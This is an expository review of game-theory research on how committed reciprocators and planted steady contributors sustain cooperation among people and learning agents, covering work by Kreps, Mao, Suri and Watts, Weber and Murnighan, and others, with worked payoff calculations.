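A selfish player may still benefit from cooperating if their partner might be committed to reciprocating. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Suppose Ann is selfish and believes there is a small chance q that Bob can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying her previous move. Otherwise, Bob is selfish too.

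If Bob ever departs from tit-for-tat, Ann knows that he is selfish, and both defect for the rest of the game, so departing gains him at most one good round. Ann can cooperate until Bob defects. If she does, she has one bad round if he is selfish and gets the full reward of cooperation if he is not. With enough rounds left, Bob does better by imitating a committed reciprocator, and Ann does better by cooperating with him.

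The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper bound that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so players in a very long game cooperate in nearly every round. The bound is high, though. With the payoffs above, the proof guarantees that Bob will keep up his imitation only while more than 2 + 8/q rounds remain, which is 22 rounds if q is 0.4. It guarantees nothing in a ten-round game. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose. In one example where the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat, the bound allows defection anywhere in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the last one.

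Even if Ann knows that Bob is selfish, he will keep pretending not to be as long as he isn't sure that she knows, and she will go along with it because she benefits too. But the result depends on the kind of partner Bob might be. If he might simply enjoy mutual cooperation, rather than follow a rule, cooperation can start only if each player thinks the other might be like this, and even then the game also has equilibria without cooperation.

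This theory covers a single game. People who play hundreds of games with different partners learn roughly how many reciprocators there are, so mistaken beliefs about that number should not last. In the long run, cooperation would then depend on how many people actually refuse to defect first.

### Four hundred games in twenty days

Mao and colleagues recruited 113 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and split them into two groups that met online at fixed times on 20 consecutive weekdays. Each day they played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new random and anonymous partner for every game. Players saw their partner's move after each round. They earned about $4.47 a day, in proportion to their points, plus $20 at the end if they missed no more than two days. The 94 who finished played an average of 375 games each.

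More than 80% cooperated in the first round on day one, compared with 40–60% in most earlier experiments. Cooperation stayed high for most of each game, dropped near the end, and jumped back up when the next game began. Over the first few days, cooperation became rarer in rounds nine and ten, as expected under unravelling. The distribution of first defections changed detectably from day to day until about day 7, but not afterwards.

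Mao and colleagues assigned each player one of eleven strategies for every game. Ten were thresholds, from defecting in round one to defecting only in round ten, and the eleventh was to cooperate until the partner defected and then defect for the rest of the game. By day 7, these strategies described more than 99% of play. Fifty-eight players moved to earlier thresholds or were otherwise willing to defect first. The other 36 followed the eleventh strategy in at least 80% of their games from day 7 onwards, and Mao and colleagues call them *resilient cooperators*. In this report's terms they are reciprocating committed agents, since they punish defection but never start it.

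Two other findings support the classification. Nobody defected in 15–20% of games, which fits a population in which 40% never defect first, because two such players would meet in 16% of games. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had cooperated for as long as their partner did and had resisted defecting first, and 33 of them were among the 36.

Across all players, the rate of cooperation stayed above 84%. At 84% cooperation, players earn an average of 3 + 0.84 × 2 = 4.68 a round, or 94% of the maximum of 5, because each earns 3 even when both defect. Mao and colleagues equate the cooperation rate with 84% of the maximum payout, which understates the earnings, since 84% is only the share players earned of what cooperation could add.

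### Round nine or round ten

Why would selfish players stop at round eight or nine instead of going on to round one? Consider one who is deciding whether to defect from round nine or to wait until round ten. The total for the game depends on the partner:

| Partner's plan | Defect from round 9 | Wait until round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never defect first | 8 × 5 + 7 + 3 = 50 | 9 × 5 + 7 = 52 |
| Defect in round 10 | 50 | 9 × 5 + 3 = 48 |
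| Defect from round 9 | 8 × 5 + 3 + 3 = 46 | 8 × 5 + 1 + 3 = 44 |

Waiting gains 2 with a committed partner and loses 2 with a selfish partner who plans to defect in round nine or ten. With a partner who defects earlier, it makes no difference. So waiting is better only if committed players outnumber these late defectors. If every selfish player is a late defector, more than half of the population must be committed.

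With 40% committed, a selfish player earns an average of 0.4 points more per game by defecting from round nine than from round ten. If all the selfish players moved to round nine, switching to round eight would again gain 0.4. But the incentive to defect earlier eventually disappears. Selfish players who already defect from round seven or eight no longer give others a reason to defect in round nine rather than wait until round ten, and the earlier defection starts, the greater the reward for continuing to cooperate with a committed partner. Once all the other selfish players defect from round seven, the best reply is to wait until round ten to defect.

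The selfish players can therefore settle into a mixture of plans. If 20% of the whole population defects from round eight, 30% from round nine and 10% in round ten, all three plans earn 47.2 a game, and no other starting round earns more. This mixture implies an overall cooperation rate of 84%, the same as in the experiment. The match is partly luck, since the real players were not all calculating, and the selfish majority first defected somewhat earlier than in this mixture, in round 8.2 on average.

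In the same mixture a committed player earns 46.2, one point less than a selfish one, because it does not defect in round ten. In the experiment, the 36 resilient cooperators earned about as much as the others on the first day and less on every later day. Mao and colleagues describe the cost as substantial. One point was worth only about half a cent, though, so if the gap was near one point a game, it came to about ten cents a day. Committed players were still far better off than in a population without any, where everyone would earn 30 once cooperation had fully unravelled.

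Most of the gain is an induced effect. If the other 60% had defected from the first round, a committed player would have cooperated for ten rounds with another committed player and for one round with anyone else. That averages 4.6 rounds, and the whole population would have cooperated 18% of the time. The rest of the 84% cooperation rate depends on how the selfish players respond, including the longer cooperation they draw from committed partners.

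This works only because the committed players retaliate. Against unconditional cooperators, a selfish player would do best to defect from the start.

### Where the 10% comes from

Every group in the experiment had resilient cooperators, so Mao and colleagues built a simulation to estimate what would have happened without them. Each of its 100 agents is either committed or selfish. Committed agents play the eleventh strategy in every game. A selfish agent counts the strategies its past opponents have used, works out what each strategy would earn against that mix, and picks the best one, with a little randomness.

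With no committed agents, selfish agents defected earlier and earlier over 400 games, until they defected from round one. When 40% of agents were committed, this unravelling stopped after 100 to 150 games, or five to eight days of the experiment. Round nine became the most common threshold, with many agents at eight and ten. This distribution resembles those of the real players and the mixture above. Cooperation held steady for 4,000 games, ten times as long as the experiment.

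Mao and colleagues also varied the share of committed agents. Below about 10%, selfish agents ended up defecting from round one. Above that, the round of their first defection rose steeply at first and approached round ten as the share approached 100%. Varying the amount of randomness barely changed the result.

The threshold lies at 10% because of the payoffs. If all the selfish players defect from round one, each faces the choice worked out in the opening discussion, where cooperating until round ten raised a player's payoff only if the chance of a retaliating partner was above 0.1. A population that has unravelled completely will therefore stay that way below 10%, while above 10% a selfish player gains by starting to cooperate.

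Complete collapse is no longer self-sustaining above the threshold, but cooperation may still be low just past it. By the same calculation, with 20% committed players, the selfish players' thresholds for defecting would range from round six to round ten, and overall cooperation would be about 66%.

A selfish agent in the simulation also learns more easily than a person could. Mao and colleagues describe the agent as counting its opponents' strategies. But a person who defects in round one never finds out whether their partner would have cooperated for another eight rounds. A real group where cooperation had already collapsed could therefore contain many people willing to reciprocate without anyone noticing.

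### Does it stop or only slow down?

Earlier researchers had mostly expected unravelling to continue. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether people cooperate more or less as they gain experience. They found that people learn to use threshold strategies, which reduces random defections early in the game, while those who have learned them defect earlier and earlier.

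Their experiment varied the payoffs and the number of rounds. For each version, a formula gives the probability of a conditionally cooperative partner at which cooperating until the partner defects earns as much as always defecting. This is nearly the calculation behind the 10% threshold, except that the cooperator does not defect in the last round, which raises the critical share for Mao and colleagues' game from 10% to 11%. For the four new versions the formula gives the following:

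| Version | Critical share | Cooperation in round one, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy payoffs, eight rounds | 19% | 88% |
| Difficult payoffs, eight rounds | 41% | 57% |
| Easy payoffs, four rounds | 41% | 45% |
| Difficult payoffs, four rounds | 100% | 20% |

Embrey and colleagues designed the two middle versions to have the same critical share, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. So the 10% threshold applies to one game with low temptation and ten rounds. A shorter game or a greater temptation would require many more committed players.

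Even in the easiest version, the most common round of first defection came about one round earlier with every ten games. Nobody played more than 30 games, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation could remain above 80% after long experience, but by the thousandth game only 20% cooperated in round four and 1% in round eight. Cooperation was still declining very slowly, although they do not rule out that it would eventually settle above zero.

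*Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) also reports simulations with the most cooperative people removed, which bear directly on the claim about resilient cooperators. Each simulated participant first played hundreds of games against someone who always defects, and those who kept cooperating longest counted as the most cooperative. Removing the top 20% or 40% made cooperation unravel somewhat faster, but the effect seemed limited.

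The two simulations differ on how much committed players matter. In Mao and colleagues' simulation, removing them leads to total collapse within 400 games. Part of the difference comes from the models' assumptions. Embrey and colleagues treat everyone as a learner, with nobody committed by construction, while Mao and colleagues keep 40% of their agents permanently committed. The month of real play is better evidence of whether unravelling stops than an extrapolation from 30 games, but both groups rely on a model to explain why it stops.

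### What else could have held cooperation up

The breaks between days may have helped sustain cooperation. During the stable phase, cooperation in rounds nine and ten still fell a little within each day and recovered by the next. From the last game of one day to the first game of the next, it rose by about 17 percentage points in round nine and by 14 in round ten.

The learning model does not reproduce this overnight recovery, which resembles the jump in repayments that Sabin and colleagues saw when a new loan began. Some of the stability may come from regular fresh starts, and a group that played without breaks might have drifted further.

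Players could also expect to meet again. With about 50 people in each group and 375 games, any two players met seven or eight times. They never knew when they would meet, but a player might reasonably have thought that exploiting people would make the whole group less cooperative. Mao and colleagues leave open whether cooperation would last without the expectation of meeting again. They also list the long games, the mild temptation to defect and the announced length of the experiment as possible reasons for the unusually high cooperation at the start.

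The 36 resilient cooperators chose their own behaviour, so they may have differed from the other players in other ways, and they could have stopped at any time. More than 40% of players looked like resilient cooperators at first, but some gave up after repeated defections in the last rounds. Anyone who picked committed people based on a single session would therefore pick some who would later defect.

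Their reasons also varied. In the survey, some cared about the other player's earnings, some felt guilty about defecting first, some thought cooperating was profitable in a month-long experiment, and some gave no reason. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to separate such motives using five-round games whose payoffs shrank by a fixed proportion each round. The faster they shrank, the more people cooperated in the last round. Chakraborty estimates that 36–45% of participants valued mutual cooperation for its own sake, 40–49% were selfish, and most of the others were altruistic. In the version where payoffs shrank fastest, only 4% cooperated unconditionally.

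The first of those groups is about as large as the group of resilient cooperators, and its behaviour suggests that commitment gives way when defecting pays enough. If mutual cooperation is worth a roughly fixed amount to someone, a large enough temptation will outweigh it, as with the trust levels of Murray and colleagues. In the month-long experiment, defecting in round ten gained a player about one cent. It's hard to say how many of the 36 would have kept cooperating if defecting had gained them ten dollars.

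### Testing the belief and the threshold

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether people's beliefs about their partners affect cooperation by changing those beliefs. According to the appendix by Embrey and colleagues, participants played 20 ten-round games, and some groups had a chance of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat. Cooperation was highest when that chance was 50%, while a chance of one in a thousand made no significant difference. But people with only human partners also cooperated a good deal, which Andreoni and Miller attribute partly to altruism that participants already had.

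A later experiment fits the argument of Kreps and colleagues less well. Cox and three coauthors (2015) had players move in turn and showed the first mover how the second had behaved in an earlier game. If cooperation depended on players hiding their selfishness, this disclosure should have reduced cooperation. Instead cooperation rose, because good records increased trust and bad ones did not reduce it. This suggests that committed players can have more effect when others can recognise them.

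Mao and colleagues offered the critical share as a hypothesis for later experiments. The closest test since then seems to be one with language models. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had societies of five agents, run on small open-weight models, play anonymous ten-round games with one another. They told none, two or all five of the agents to remain cooperative and resist retaliating. With two such agents present, the ordinary agents cooperated more if they ran on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and less if they ran on models trained mainly to follow instructions.

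The committed agents in that test were closer to unconditional cooperators than to the resilient cooperators, because their instructions discouraged retaliation. The test also could not have located a 10% threshold, because a single committed agent already makes up 20% of a society of five. With two committed agents, half of each ordinary agent's partners are committed.

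## Experiments that plant cooperators among people

In the month-long experiment, the people who refused to defect first had chosen that behaviour themselves. In other experiments, researchers plant a committed player, either a computer program or an accomplice, who follows a fixed rule in every round. They then compare these groups with groups that have no planted player. The induced effect is the difference in how the other participants behave.

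Nearly all the planted players in these experiments contribute fully whatever the others do, and the people around them don't know that anyone is planted. Where people can see what each member gives, each extra unit the planted player gives raises the others' combined contribution by 0.5 to 1.4 units. Any effect on people who have no direct contact with the planted player is too small to detect.

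### What a steady contributor loses

Most of these experiments use the public goods game, in which every member gets back the same fraction M of the group's total contributions. With M = 0.4, a person who contributes one unit loses 0.6, whatever the others do. In a group of six, that unit returns 2.4 in total, so the group gains 1.4.

A committed contributor loses 1 − M on each extra unit it gives and gains M on each extra unit others give, so it breaks even when each of its extra units leads the rest of the group to give (1 − M)/M more units in total. That is 1.5 units when M is 0.4 and half a unit when M is two-thirds. The same response from others can therefore leave a committed contributor with a loss in one experiment and a gain in another with a higher M.

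### Four planted players in a network of 24

Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, placed 24 people on a network in which everyone had five neighbours. Each player's earnings depended on their own contribution and those of their neighbours, with M = 0.4. Players had 10 points in each of ten rounds, and after each round they saw what each neighbour had given. The five network shapes ranged from four separate, fully linked groups of six to a random network in which a player's neighbours were rarely linked to each other.

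With people in all 24 positions, contributions declined in much the same way on every network. Suri and Watts then replaced four of the people with a program that gave all 10 points every round, without telling the other 20. They spread the four out so that nearly every person had exactly one planted neighbour. On every network, the 20 people gave more than people had in the all-human games. In a parallel set of games the program gave nothing, and the people gave less.

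Suri and Watts divided the increase in the 20 people's contributions by the increase in contributions from the four planted positions. This ratio was 0.80 on one network, between 1.00 and 1.09 on three, and 1.38 on the fifth. They call the planted players cost-effective on four of the five networks, because the others' extra contributions at least matched the planted players' own. But a planted player needs a ratio of 1.5 to recover its own loss. At a ratio of 1, it loses 0.2 for each extra point it gives, while total welfare rises by 2.8. A subsidy of 0.2 a point would cover the loss and leave most of the gain, even if administering it cost several times as much as the payment.

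The differences between networks may be chance, since each network had only two to four games with generous planted players. Those games also took place in the weeks after most of the all-human games.

A third series tested placement by arranging the four planted players in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two planted neighbours and others had none. People with two gave more than people with none, but less than people with one had given in the earlier series. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity nearby encourages free riding. People two links away from a planted player gave slightly less than people in the same positions in all-human games. A general decline in contributions does not explain this, since a further set of all-human games at the end of the study showed, if anything, a small rise.

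They advise spreading committed players out so that each one reaches people who have no other committed neighbour. In the karate club simulation of Murray and colleagues, by contrast, the links between the held agents helped keep them influential. Those agents were competing to be chosen as partners, whereas players in this experiment could not choose their neighbours.

### One planted player in a group of four

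*Suckers or Saviors* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) reports two experiments in which an accomplice contributed in all 20 rounds. In each round, each of the four group members either kept 60 units or put them into a project that paid 40 units to every member, so M was two-thirds. Members could see each other's past choices but not who had made them.

In the first experiment, the three ordinary members of a group with an accomplice contributed in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds on average, compared with about 7 in groups without one. The gap was widest in the last five rounds, when ordinary members contributed 65% of the time with an accomplice and 36% without.

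Groups with an accomplice earned 10,587 units, against 8,780 in the other groups. Each contribution adds 100 units to a group's earnings, so the difference amounts to about 18 extra contributions. Ten came from the accomplice and eight from the other three members, who contributed more in response. The accomplice earned 2,315 units, slightly more than the 2,195 of an average member in the other groups, though the difference was not statistically significant. The other three members earned about 2,760 each. The accomplice did not lose money by committing because the return on contributions was high, but would have lost money if M had been 0.4 and the others had responded the same way.

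However, the comparison groups are a problem, because Weber and Murnighan left out those in which somebody voluntarily contributed steadily. This removed one of the six groups without an accomplice in the first experiment and five of the nine in the second. They kept any equally generous people in the groups with an accomplice. The following table shows the average number of contributions in the last 16 rounds. The last column adds the missing groups back, using the article's averages for them.

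| | Ordinary members, with accomplice | No accomplice, as published | No accomplice, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 9.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Second experiment | 11.2 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The published comparison is between groups with a steady contributor and groups without one. Some ordinary groups would have produced a steady contributor anyway, so the last column is the relevant one for deciding whether to plant one. On that basis, the accomplice adds one or two contributions per person over 16 rounds, and each of its extra contributions leads the others to make between half and one more. The two experiments had 34 groups in total, so an effect of this size could be due to chance.

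In the second experiment, members received short descriptions of one another, which presented the accomplice as either a doctoral student or a part-time secretary. People contributed 12.3 times alongside the student and 9.7 times alongside the secretary, yet everyone in the secretary's groups ranked the secretary as the least influential member. Weber and Murnighan think that a steady contributor makes cooperation look like the group's norm. People with an accomplice described more cooperative norms in this experiment, but they answered after playing, so they may have been describing their own choices.

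### When people see only the total

A planted player may have little influence if nobody can tell what it is doing. That could explain why the bot's rule made so little difference in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*. Each of 236 people had 100 tokens a round and played with two other people and a bot labelled as either human or AI. After each round, people saw only the group's total. A total of 190 could mean that one member gave 100 and the other three gave 30 each, or that all four gave about 47.

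Average contributions started at 40–50 tokens and ended at 30–40. Groups with a bot that gave nothing came between those with a bot that always gave everything and those with one that matched the group's previous average, so contributions did not follow the order of the bots' generosity. The statistical estimates hold constant what the others gave in the previous round, presumably including the bot, so they could miss any effect the bot had by changing that amount. But the raw averages also differed by only a few tokens. The experiment had no all-human groups, so it only compares one kind of bot with another.

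The AI label made a difference of at most 5 tokens in 100. People could not see what the machine gave, so this result does not show whether they imitate a machine less readily than a person. People may also react differently when machines are in the majority. The same paper cites an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Letting members punish one another narrowed that gap, but it closed only when they could also reward one another.

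### Leaders who are free to give up

A member's contribution is most visible when it is made first and everyone else sees the amount before deciding. Gächter and Renner (2014) studied this in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, with 96 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, again with M = 0.4. In half of the groups, a randomly chosen member went first. These leaders were not committed agents, because they could give any amount they liked. Their behaviour therefore shows what commitment would have to prevent.

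Groups with a leader contributed an average of 9.64 tokens per person and groups without one 10.24, a difference well within what chance could produce. Followers gave more when the leader gave more, but on average gave 1.63 tokens less than the leader. Leaders cut their contributions as the game went on, and cooperation declined much as it did in groups without a leader.

Gächter and Renner also paid people for accurate estimates of what others would give. In the first round, followers' estimates depended strongly on the leader's contribution. In later rounds, a follower's estimate of what the other followers would give rose by 0.37 tokens for each extra token from the leader, and by 0.52 for each extra token the other followers had given in the previous round. Followers then gave roughly what they expected others to give. Gächter and Renner conclude that a leader can do little to correct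 a bad start.

Their estimates also allow a rough calculation of what a leader who never gave in might have achieved. If the leader always gives 20 tokens, the equations for followers' beliefs and contributions settle at about 16.5 tokens per follower. Starting from followers who give 5 and expect 5, contributions rise to 7.8, 10.1 and 11.8 over the next three rounds. These results are more hopeful than the paper's conclusion, but they probably overstate the leader's effect. The leaders were reacting to their followers, so part of the link between the two contributions may run from followers to leader. The experiments with planted players avoid that problem, and they found weaker responses.

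### Why partial matching limits one contributor

Many people are *conditional cooperators*, who give more when they expect others to give more. Researchers measure this by asking each person how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) classified 55% of their participants as conditional cooperators and 23% as free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12% were "triangle contributors", who give more as others do up to a point, and then give less. Triangle contributors might help explain why people gave less with two planted neighbours than with one.

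Conditional cooperators tend to match others only in part, which economists call imperfect conditional cooperation. Suppose each member of a group of four gives 90% of what the other three gave on average in the previous round. If everyone starts at the same level, contributions fall by a tenth each round, to 39% of their starting level by round ten. Cooperation in this group decays towards zero even though none of its members is a free rider.

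Now suppose one member always gives 20 tokens. The other three settle where each gives x = m(20 + 2x)/3, which works out as

x = 20m/(3 − 2m).

Suppose one member of a group of four always contributes 20 tokens, and each of the others contributes a fraction m of the average of what the other three give. Their contributions settle at 15 tokens each when m is 0.9, 11.4 when m is 0.8 and 5 when m is 0.5. The committed contributor stops the decay, but small shortfalls in matching add up because each person also matches the others' shortfalls.

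A free rider lowers contributions much more. If one of the three ordinary members gives nothing and m is 0.9, the other two settle at 8.6 tokens and the three average 5.7 instead of 15. With free riders making up 23% of people, more than half of groups of three would contain at least one. If a second committed contributor replaced one of the two matchers, the remaining matcher would give 12, well short of 20.

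### How far the example spreads

Because people only partly match what others give, an example also weakens as it passes from person to person. In Suri and Watts's network, a planted player's five neighbours together add about 1 point for every extra point the player gives, or about 0.2 points each. If the planted player gives 5 points more than a person would have given, each neighbour gives about 1 more. At the same rate, someone linked to one of those neighbours gives about 0.2 more, on a scale of 10. Twenty games were too few to detect such a small change, so the result rules out only a strong chain reaction.

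In *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, Liu, Safin and colleagues (2015) tested whether generosity or selfishness spreads from one partner to the next. The first partner in each chain was a computer posing as a person, which gave either 9 of its 10 tokens or only 1. The participant who met it then played once with a second participant, who went on to another partner. The 125 students never played the same partner twice. After a generous first partner, people gave 4.7 tokens in their next game instead of 4.3, which could be chance. After a selfish one, they gave 2.8 instead of 4.5. Across the two kinds of chain, each extra token from the computer raised the next person's contribution by 0.24 tokens and the following person's by 0.04.

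*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) also suggests that selfishness spreads more easily than generosity, though its experiment had no planted players. In networks of about 20 people, each person chose every round whether to pay 50 points per neighbour so that each neighbour received 100. Where links were fixed, going from no cooperating neighbours to all cooperating neighbours roughly doubled the odds that a defector would start to cooperate, and cut the odds that a cooperator would stop by a factor of about ten. If those figures carry over to planted players, steady cooperators are better at keeping others cooperating than at winning over people who have already stopped. The people in this experiment were reacting to each other, though, so the figures are weaker evidence than the planted experiments. Suri and Watts found no such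 imbalance between the influence of generous and selfish neighbours.

Jordan and colleagues also studied networks in which 30% of pairs had a chance to make or break a link after each round. Cooperation held up in these networks but fell in the fixed ones. In the first four rounds, while people were making new links quickly, defectors often switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours were doing, perhaps to attract better partners. Neighbours' cooperation began to matter only once the links had settled. A committed cooperator may therefore have less influence as an example where people can change partners easily.

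### A robot whose rule everyone knows

In groups, planted players mostly contribute unconditionally, partly because a player who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts the cooperators, who may take it as a sign to stop too. With only two players, withholding a contribution hurts only the other player, so a committed player can reciprocate.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told 100 students that they would play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a robot following the Grim trigger rule, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game. A student earned 75 points a round from mutual cooperation, or 120 points once for defecting against the cooperating robot and 30 in each round after that. After each round, the game continued with a known probability δ (not the trust level here). Always cooperating earns 75/(1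 − δ) on average, and defecting at once earns 120 + 30δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal when δ is 0.5. At 0.7, cooperation earns 250 and defection 190.

In the first round, 9.5% of students cooperated when δ was 0.1 and 76% when it was 0.7. The experiment had no human opponents for comparison, but Duffy and colleagues report that this response to δ is much stronger than in earlier experiments between people, who have to guess what their partner will do. So a reciprocator whose rule is certain has a large induced effect if the relationship is likely to last, and very little if it is likely to end soon. The effect also depends on how unforgiving the robot is. Against tit-for-tat, a milder punisher, cooperation would be worthwhile only when δ was above 0.75.

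Even with everything spelled out, only two of the 100 students made the most profitable choice every time. About half cooperated at least once after they had already defected, which gained them nothing because the robot never cooperates again after a defection. Others cooperated at first and then defected, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last, so cooperation fell within games even though the incentive to cooperate stayed the same. Students who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to cooperate after defecting but more likely to defect on a guess that the game was about to end. Commitment by one side can remove doubt about that side's behaviour, but a little of the decline in cooperation seen between people remains.

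### Minutes of play and a few cents

In Suri and Watts's network experiment, players had at most five and a half minutes to make decisions in each game. Each point was worth one cent, and a player who kept all 10 points instead of contributing them gained 6 cents a round. In Weber and Murnighan's first experiment, units were lottery tickets, and the prizes and group totals suggest that each contribution cost the contributor 6 or 7 cents in expected winnings.

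Suri and Watts checked some of the obvious objections. Contributions were similar at one cent and at half a cent a point, a preliminary version of their game closely reproduced earlier laboratory results, and people who had played up to 40 games behaved like newcomers. But halving a very small stake is weak evidence about how people behave when stakes are large. Someone who will match a neighbour when it costs 6 cents might not do so when it takes a day's work.

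A longer game could make planted players either more or less effective. Ordinary members need time to notice that somebody never stops contributing, and the accomplices' effect was strongest in the last five of 20 rounds. But people may also learn that such a player never retaliates. Weber and Murnighan describe a 1965 experiment by Lave in which people paired with an unconditional cooperator cooperated at first, then defected steadily once they realised that nothing would provoke a response. Nobody has kept a planted contributor in a group for anything like the month that Mao and colleagues' players spent together.

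In all of these experiments, the planted player was present from the start. The proposal to stop cooperation from decaying will often be applied to groups where cooperation is already falling, and Gächter and Renner's results suggest that followers give a leader's example less weight once they have seen one another contribute little. The planted players were also programs or accomplices who concealed their role, so these experiments cannot show whether people would follow an example they knew somebody had paid for.

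## Experiments with software agents that learn or run on language models

The planted players drew extra contributions from people even though they gave unconditionally and never punished anyone. Software agents that learn from their own payoffs instead come to exploit a partner that always cooperates and to cooperate with one that reciprocates. Agents that run on large language models are harder to predict. In the most direct test so far, one or two bots that always gave everything kept the other agents' contributions from falling, but the effect disappeared when the other agents moved to a new group.

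### A fixed agent as part of the environment

A reinforcement learner tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward. It treats other agents as part of its environment, which keeps changing if they are learning too. An agent with a fixed rule does not change, so the learner can settle on a best response to it.

If a learner repeatedly plays the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 against an unconditional cooperator, it learns to defect every time, because defecting earns more. Against tit-for-tat, the best response depends on how much the learner values future payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9, meaning each round's payoff is valued at 90% of the previous round's, always defecting is worth 2 in total, alternating between defection and cooperation is worth about 5.8, and always cooperating is worth 10. Cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat if the discount factor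 is above c/b. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) therefore treats reciprocity as the goal of training, and unconditional cooperation as an outcome to avoid.

In most games, cooperating takes a long sequence of moves, not a single action. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that reciprocates in such games. It first learns two strategies, a cooperative one that maximises the two players' total payoff and a selfish one. It then keeps estimating how much its partner has gained by departing from cooperation. When that gain passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly until the partner has lost more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. Learners trained against a partner that always cooperated learned to exploit it, while those trained against the reciprocating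 agent learned to cooperate.

Reciprocity is hard to sustain if nobody is committed to it. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, so a learner among reciprocators has no reason to keep reciprocating. Once enough agents have stopped retaliating, defectors do better again. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which imitators cycled endlessly between cooperative and uncooperative phases. A committed reciprocator would not drift like this. Partner choice can also give agents a reason to reciprocate. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), learners matched at random learned to always defect, while those that could choose their partners learned tit-for-tat.

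### Reciprocators among ten thousand players

In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mixed learners with fixed agents on a grid of 10,000 players, each with four neighbours. Each round, every player either helps all its neighbours or helps none. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raises the neighbour's by 1.1. The fixed agents follow a loose form of tit-for-tat, in which they pick one neighbour at random each round and copy its last move.

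With only learners, about 29% of players cooperated. With only fixed agents, cooperation stayed at its starting level of 50%. Cooperation rose above 50% when fixed agents made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the population, and was almost universal when they made up more than 80%.

Learners with two or more fixed neighbours always came to prefer cooperation. Cooperating lowers a learner's payoff by 0.4 a round. Each fixed neighbour has a one in four chance of copying the cooperation, which adds an average of 1.1/4 to the learner's payoff in the next round, or about 0.25 after discounting. Two fixed neighbours are therefore enough to make up for the loss, but one is not. Only about 26% of learners have two or more fixed neighbours when a quarter of the population is fixed, compared with 95% when three-quarters is.

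Learners can also influence fixed agents. Fixed copiers have no tendency towards cooperation, but a few learners among them raised the whole population to nearly full cooperation, so Sheng and colleagues describe the learners as the catalysts. But the benefit of helping was eleven times its cost, and cooperation fell as the cost rose. By the same calculation, once the cost passes about 0.29 (with a benefit of 1.29), even four fixed neighbours are too few.

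### One agent that ignores the rule

Engineers sometimes design learners to maximise total welfare instead of their own payoff, for instance in wind farms, where each turbine affects the wind that reaches the others. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) asked what happens when one agent does not follow such a learning rule.

The rule gives every agent a "mood". A content agent repeats its action and rarely experiments. If its payoff changes, it may become discontent and choose actions at random until it accepts a new outcome, and it is more likely to accept one with a high payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting lowers the partner's payoff, so the partner becomes discontent and starts acting at random, which makes the defector discontent too. Play settles for long only when everyone is content, which in the long run happens where total payoff is highest.

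In their example, mutual cooperation pays 0.5 each and mutual defection 0.2 each, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and its partner nothing. Player 2 follows the rule throughout:

| Player 1 | Long-run outcome | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | Both cooperate | 1.0 |
| Always cooperates | Player 2 defects | 0.8 |
| Acts at random | All outcomes equally often | 0.75 on average |
| Always defects | Both defect | 0.4 |

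Shah and Marden work out the second case, and the fourth follows by the same reasoning. A player that always cooperates never becomes discontent, so the commitment removes the feedback that was keeping player 2 cooperative, and player 2 can defect without consequences.

Committing an agent to its action in the best outcome can sharply lower the group's total payoff. In a three-player example, the best outcome has a total payoff of 1.0, and player 3 chooses action B. If player 3 is fixed on B, the total falls to 0.2. Player 1 gets nothing in the best outcome and accepts it only because the others can affect its payoff. Once player 3 stops responding, player 1's payoff depends only on its own action, so it chooses a different action that gives it 0.1.

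Shah and Marden prove that no learning rule based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs can withstand such a player in every game. They also prove that under any welfare-maximising rule of this kind, some player in some game gains by switching to another rule. Agents that could communicate or identify the deviating player might do better. The results describe where play ends up as players' experiments become very rare, not how long it takes to get there.

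### Changing how a group shares its resources

In the trading network, choosing randomly among tied partners did more for welfare than holding five agents at full trust. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) also changes the rules without fixing any agent's behaviour. In its simulation, cooperators contribute to pools shared with their neighbours, the pools grow, and an allocation rule divides the proceeds. Agents tend to copy others who do better.

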